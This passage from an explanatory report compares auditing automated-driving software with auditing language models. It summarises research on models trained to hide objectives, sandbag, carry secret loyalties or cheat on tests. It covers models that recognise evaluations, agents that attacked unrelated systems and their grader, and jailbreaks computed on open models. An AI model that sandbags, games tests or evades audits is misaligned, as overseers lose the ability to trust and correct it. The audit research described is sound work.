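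The assessor would still have to establish that the sealed software is the same as the software in the cars. The most direct way is to buy a car from a dealer and feed simulated sensor data to its computer, which is in effect a sealed copy of the stack. Manufacturers do this themselves and call it hardware-in-the-loop testing. The six cameras in Seyam and colleagues' experiment produce about 24 million colour values per set of images, so ten sets a second would come to roughly 240 megabytes per second. A cable can carry that, but the manufacturer would have to explain the format and let the computer accept the data.

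Some of the failures might come from unrealistic images, so the assessor should retest the most important failures on a track. Secrecy is also incomplete, because someone with enough inputs and outputs can train a network to imitate the original. The manufacturer would probably want a contract that forbids this.

There appears to be no public record of an approval authority testing a car with a sealed copy of its software. But the lorry study by Warner, Eddy and colleagues shows that a company can let others search its software for failures.

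### Signals, escrow and proof

A manufacturer could instead keep the software and release a few signals from each test drive, such as when the car detected a trailer, its confidence in the detection and the path it planned. The assessor can partly check whether the signals are genuine. If the car began to brake for the trailer before the reported detection time, something is wrong with the data. The developers of a pure end-to-end network might have to train an additional output for the tester, and that output might show a detected trailer even if the trailer had no effect on the planned path. Crash investigators have obtained internal data, but the EU's approval rules do not require cars to log these signals.

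Under an escrow agreement, a third party stores the software and releases it only in agreed circumstances. Businesses often use escrow to make sure they can maintain a program if its supplier goes bankrupt. For a driving system, the trigger could be a fatal crash or a court order. Escrow would preserve evidence even if the manufacturer, which has a duty to keep its files for ten years, no longer existed. It wouldn't help an authority decide whether to approve a car. The escrow company would need a new deposit after every update, including the tools to run the software, and would have to check that the deposit matches the software in the cars. Escrow for the approval of driving systems seems to have been described but not used.

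Cryptography offers a way to verify a result without seeing the model. Let w be the model's weights, x an input that the tester chooses, such as a set of camera images, and y = f(x, w) the planned path:

1. Before the test, the manufacturer publishes a commitment c, a short code calculated from w and a secret random number. Nobody can work out w from c, and the manufacturer can't later find other weights that fit it.
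2. The tester chooses x.
3. The manufacturer calculates y, together with a proof that weights matching c produce y from x.
4. The tester checks the proof using only c, x and y. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

This is called a zero-knowledge proof, because the tester learns nothing about w beyond what y reveals. Researchers have made such proofs for image classifiers and language models, but making one takes far more computing than running the model. A ten-second cut-in with ten decisions a second needs 100 proofs. If each took a minute, 100 cut-ins would take about a week. The proof also does not show that the images were realistic or that customers' cars contain the same weights. Zero-knowledge proofs for driving systems also appear to be only a proposal.

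A simpler use of cryptography would strengthen de Gelder and Op den Camp's procedure. The applicant could submit a checksum of the full log with each rating. The assessor would then choose 20 logs at random and read them at the applicant's premises. If the applicant altered a log after learning of the choice, the checksum would no longer match. The applicant could still have falsified the logs from the start, so the assessor would also have to rerun some of the simulations.

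### What the UN has begun

In its October 2026 proposal on end-to-end systems, presented at a UN meeting in Sydney, Japan also says they can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, because they depend less on detailed maps. Once the UN group has identified the problems, Japan wants it to discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then to consider changing the rules, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

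The proposal does not call for access to model weights, but investigators can learn much about the cause of an accident without it. If the manufacturer stores each software version, the sensor data and the random numbers used, an investigator can have the manufacturer reproduce a decision exactly. If the sun was low, for example, the investigator could then remove it from the images and see whether the car brakes in time. The group's next session is due in The Hague in December. A separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

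In September 2026, the UN working party also set up a task force on exchanging information for scenarios. Discussions had at first focused on a shared database. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*, participants at a Paris workshop in November 2025 turned to a tool for sharing information that helps people create scenarios. A later proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information*, included lessons from incident investigations. If investigators in one country found that a car had failed to detect a white trailer in low sun, authorities elsewhere could test other cars for the same weakness without access to anyone's software.

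The proposed terms of reference in GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI* would bar the task force from producing a regulatory catalogue, scenarios for use in regulations or any requirements on how to use them. The task force must decide by consensus and has two years to present its results, so they may not arrive until September 2028. It will also propose how much of the information to publish. Publication would help independent testers, but manufacturers could tune their cars to what is published. Authorities could limit this by publishing the kind of situation, such as a pale trailer in low sun, and keeping the speeds, distances and angles of their own tests secret.

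## What do driving rules teach about auditing other AI systems?

Companies that build language models keep their weights and training data as secret as carmakers keep their driving software, and auditors disagree about how much of this they need to see. Researchers have tested both sides by training language models to hide something and asking others to find it.

### Five objections to black-box audits

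Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need white-box access. They also want "outside-the-box" access, their term for access to documentation, source code and training data. They list five limitations of testing a system only through its inputs and outputs. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms for businesses and regulators, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe.

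An AI system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. Casper and colleagues therefore expect black-box testers to choose inputs by rules of thumb and to miss unusual failures such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. O'Neil replies that auditors can instead obtain a system's historical data and see how it treated actual people. This is a strong answer for an algorithm that has already assessed a million patients. But a system has no such records before release, and they can't show how it would respond to something nobody has tried. The company also has to hand them over, so auditors need more than the ability to send the system inputs.

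Without such records, the 3/p rule limits what a tester can conclude. If a language model answers 10,000 randomly chosen questions without a harmful answer, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of harmful answers is below about 0.03 per cent. A service that answers 100 million questions a day could still give 30,000 harmful answers daily.

Black-box testers also can't study the parts of a system separately, such as a language model and the filter that checks its answers. O'Neil accepts this but doesn't see it as a flaw, because an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and whoever repairs the system should find the faulty part. That works for many audits, but not for a language model with a filter. If the filter blocks every dangerous answer, the system passes the test, even though the model may still be able to explain how to make a weapon. Anyone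 who steals the model's weights or gets past the filter can then use that ability. An auditor who has to judge this risk needs to test the model without its filter.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased, and that developers who know the tests can adjust its answers to them without correcting the fault. O'Neil replies that the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system passes consistently, and suggests using a battery of tests. But Volkswagen's diesels also passed laboratory tests consistently, so a battery of tests is convincing only if the developer can't predict it and the system can't detect it.

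The fourth limitation is that the reasons a language model gives for an answer often don't match how it reached the answer. O'Neil agrees, considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense", and would test for harm instead. That approach is persuasive if the auditor wants to know whether a lender treats two groups differently, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant who has a legal right to an explanation. White-box access may not help that applicant much either, since Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models remains unsolved.

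Finally, black-box tests show little about how to correct a failure. O'Neil argues that auditors shouldn't correct failures, because someone paid to fix problems has a reason to look for fixable ones. Separating the two jobs is sensible, but a regulator still has to judge whether a correction worked. A developer can train a model on the examples the auditor found without fixing the underlying problem. NHTSA had a similar difficulty when reports of Waymo's cars passing school buses continued after a recall.

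A tester with access to the model itself can run tests that questions alone do not allow. The tester can retrain the model to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. The tester can also use gradients to search for harmful inputs. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but the search can find strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try. Researchers used open models to calculate some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. An attack calculated on a surrogate can therefore work against a language model whose internals are secret, although printed patterns for traffic signs rarely transferred to commercial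 cars.

An auditor can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. For example, outside tests can support the claim that a model doesn't pander to its users' political views only by collecting examples in which it didn't. If the auditor also finds no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal signals, the evidence is stronger, though the auditor may have searched in the wrong way.

### Looking for planted secrets

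In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the program that scores a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained the model not to admit what it was doing, then asked four teams to find its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

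This appears to support Casper and colleagues, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. The winning teams examined the model's internals and also searched the training data, which included documents describing the biases. Four teams and one model are too few to compare kinds of access reliably.

A larger comparison gave a different result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach the behaviour and two to teach the model not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

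| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Access | Successful investigations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with many varied openings | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message, with many varied openings | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Dictate the first words of the model's answers, with many varied openings | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Read the results of a standard set of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
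| Alter internal signals to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, another model generated the varied openings. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary conversation.

One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. None of the white-box tools helped to find it. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

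White-box tools did help with some models. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and ordinary conversation revealed this in one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal signals into features that people can label, revealed it in eight, but two of the black-box methods revealed it in 15. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

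These results support O'Neil's view that black-box methods can work well, but they don't show that a customer's access is enough. Customers using a chat window usually can't dictate the first words of an answer or have the model continue raw text. The white-box tools didn't give the auditor the training data, and the auditor often failed to use what they did find. When features pointed to the format of programming contests, for example, it asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was cheating on tests. A more capable auditor might get more from the same signals.

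Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark could not test whether an auditor would accuse an innocent one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which deliberately underperformed to conceal their abilities during a test, and the other three had harmless oddities such as using double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours examining the models' answers, trying different prompts and checking internal signals for deception. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models.

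The second team then got another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at least two right 81 per cent of the time. But training on a single correct example of the task was enough to make the sandbagging models perform at their full ability. It sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement was poor evidence of sandbagging. A regulator that needs to know what a model can do could therefore require this training before the test, without first proving that the model is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags without having been set up to do so may be harder to retrain than the ones they prepared for the study.

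Examining an AI system's training data can reveal problems that questioning the system misses. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician in harmful ways, but only with certain users. Five fixed black-box methods never detected this loyalty unless the auditor knew who the politician was, and even then the best method succeeded in only 17 per cent of attempts. When a language model rated samples of the training data instead, it picked out harmful examples even where they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though with more false alarms. A random sample of 100 conversations from such data has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one harmful example (1 − 0.96875¹⁰⁰). The loyalty was extreme, so the examples were probably easier to recognise than those for a subtler bias.

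In an experiment with models trained to have clinical biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded much more often when the reasoning a model wrote before answering mentioned its bias (a correlation of 0.79). If a developer withholds this reasoning, auditors may lose much of what makes such audits work. Even when a model doesn't write down what it is hiding, its internal signals may still contain it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act on the user's gender without stating it, and found strong signals for "female" inside the network while it refused to answer.

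### What outside evaluators can see now

Governments mostly test leading models by agreement with the developers. In May 2026, the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that these agreements renegotiated arrangements from the Biden administration. CAISI may receive versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. It could then test a model without its filter. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release by agreement.

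The public learns little about the American tests. In August, the White House decided not to publish its voluntary framework for vetting AI models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September, six companies signed an accord, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

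The non-profit METR has had some of the deepest access of any outside group. For an early review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of a later report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work, and assessed whether the redactions were reasonable. The EU similarly requires vehicle manufacturers to keep their confidential analyses open for inspection, but Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily.

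In October 2026, Anthropic went further and began giving METR staff access similar to its employees', as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

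METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than the Dutch authority has told the public about its assessment of Tesla, but they still can't check the reasoning. Redaction doesn't always cause this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

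Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to make such access compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he described "embedded evaluators" who would work inside each leading AI company. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he listed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development.

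A law would matter because a company can currently choose its evaluator and end the arrangement. An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that developers couldn't pick the most lenient one. Vehicle regulators have not fully solved this problem. A carmaker can choose which EU country's authority to apply to, and a full EU approval from any of them is valid in all the others. A law on embedded evaluators should also specify who decides what to redact. If the company decides, the evaluators can learn a great deal that the public can never assess.

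### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Most other evaluators lack this legal power. Providers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can first demand documents. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating risks on a very large scale, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

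The article doesn't mention weights or training data, although "technical means" is broad enough to cover running tests on the weights. It lets the Commission investigate models but doesn't require approval, so a provider can release a model without waiting for the Commission to test it.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Providers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the code, evaluators should get the access they need, which can include a model's internal signals and versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

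For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act's rules fall between Casper's and O'Neil's positions. National authorities are to have access to documents and training data, but they can demand source code only if other tests and audits have proved insufficient and they need the code to assess compliance. The Commission has tried to postpone the rules for these systems.

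The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. They do not apply directly to a car's driving software, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new type-approval rules for vehicles. Future rules could therefore require manufacturers to explain how they chose the data for a driving network, which current rules do not specifically require.

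### Which vehicle rules carry over?

Tests chosen by the authority should work well for language models, and they cost far less than track tests. One copy of a model that takes ten seconds per question can answer 30,000 questions in about three and a half days. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read the questions and train the next version on them. The authority would need a sealed copy of the model, or an enforceable promise that the developer will not keep the questions.

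The duty to open confidential files may be even more useful for language models than for cars, because training data was so informative in the experiments. A law could require developers to keep their training data, internal test results and risk analyses available for inspection before and after release. Developers wouldn't have to send copies, so this would expose few of their secrets to theft.

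Auditing a developer's processes suits a product that changes often. An inspector can't repeat every test for every new version, but can check how the developer screens its training data and how it decides whether a model is safe to release. Just as vehicle testers inject faults into a car, an inspector could add a few harmful examples to a copy of the training data and see whether the developer's screening catches them.

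Incident reporting for other AI systems needs different thresholds from crash reporting. American rules on reporting crashes depend mostly on visible harm. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so a rule based on harm might have missed it. A better trigger would be behaviour, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access. Regulators would also need an equivalent of mileage, such as the hours agents worked, to tell whether a model has many incidents because it is dangerous or because it is widely used.

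Investigators need access after an incident too. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions an outside investigation of misbehaving agents should answer and the access it might require. The logs in automated cars are a precedent, but they record little of the software's reasoning. Records of an AI agent's work should include the instructions it received, the actions it took and any reasoning it wrote.

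Tying approval to a software version is harder when the product runs on the company's servers. A tester can buy a car and compare its software with the approved version, but a customer of an online model never receives a copy. The company can change the model overnight, or keep the weights and alter the filter, the standing instructions or the tools the model may use, so an approval would have to cover all of these. The authority could open customer accounts without identifying itself, as Euro NCAP can buy cars from dealers, and use them to repeat some of its tests. This would reveal large changes in behaviour, but only an inspector with access to the servers could confirm that the company is running the approved version.

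### Where the comparison breaks down

A driving system has one task within a declared operational design domain (ODD), whereas people use the same language model to write contracts, discuss symptoms and control other software. Testers can't sample these uses in realistic proportions if nobody knows how common each will be. Regulators could restore some limits by approving particular applications. A model that sorts patients in a hospital could have its own ODD that defines the patients, tasks and supervision. Someone would still have to separately assess the model's abilities outside that domain.

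Harm from other AI systems is also harder to measure. Death rates allow at least a rough comparison between automated cars and human drivers. Regulators have no such baseline for how often a model manipulates a lonely user or gives slightly biased advice. For the gravest risks, such as help with a biological weapon, they can't wait until the first cases occur to estimate a rate.

People may also misuse a model on purpose, which makes rare failures matter more. Suppose a prompt picked at random from some set has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past a model's safeguards. That rate might be acceptable for ordinary users. But an attacker who uses a program to try 10,000 such prompts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse or share the successful prompt. The tester therefore has to look for the worst input anyone could find, however rare it is in ordinary use.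 In driving, this resembles tampering more than ordinary traffic, and gradients help a tester most with tampering. The case for white-box access is therefore stronger for a general model that attackers want to misuse than for a car in ordinary traffic.

The most awkward difference from driving systems is that a language model may recognise when it is being tested. There is much evidence of this in language models, but no one appears to have documented it in a driving system. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Taylor and colleagues also cite research in which leading models behaved differently when they were being evaluated.

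By 2026, models' suspicion that they were being tested was already limiting what outsiders could conclude. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, describes preliminary tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model so often remarked on being in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real tendencies without substantial further experiments. A model that kept such suspicions to itself would be even harder to assess, because testers could mistake its behaviour for ordinary good behaviour.

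Access to a model's internals gives auditors one way to check whether it behaves better when it recognises a test. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with being tested, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. An outsider who could only send it questions could not have run this experiment. But altering internal signals can also create misbehaviour. In *AuditBench*, models that the auditor had altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have.

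Testers can also make the test harder to recognise. Paired tests that differ only in the clues that it is a test are harder to arrange for a language model than for a car, because the request itself may be the clue. Few real users leave an AI agent alone with a company's secrets and an obvious opportunity to steal them. The most convincing tests would start from records of real work and change one detail. The developer holds those records, and they contain its customers' private information, so an evaluator inside the company can build such tests much more easily than one outside.
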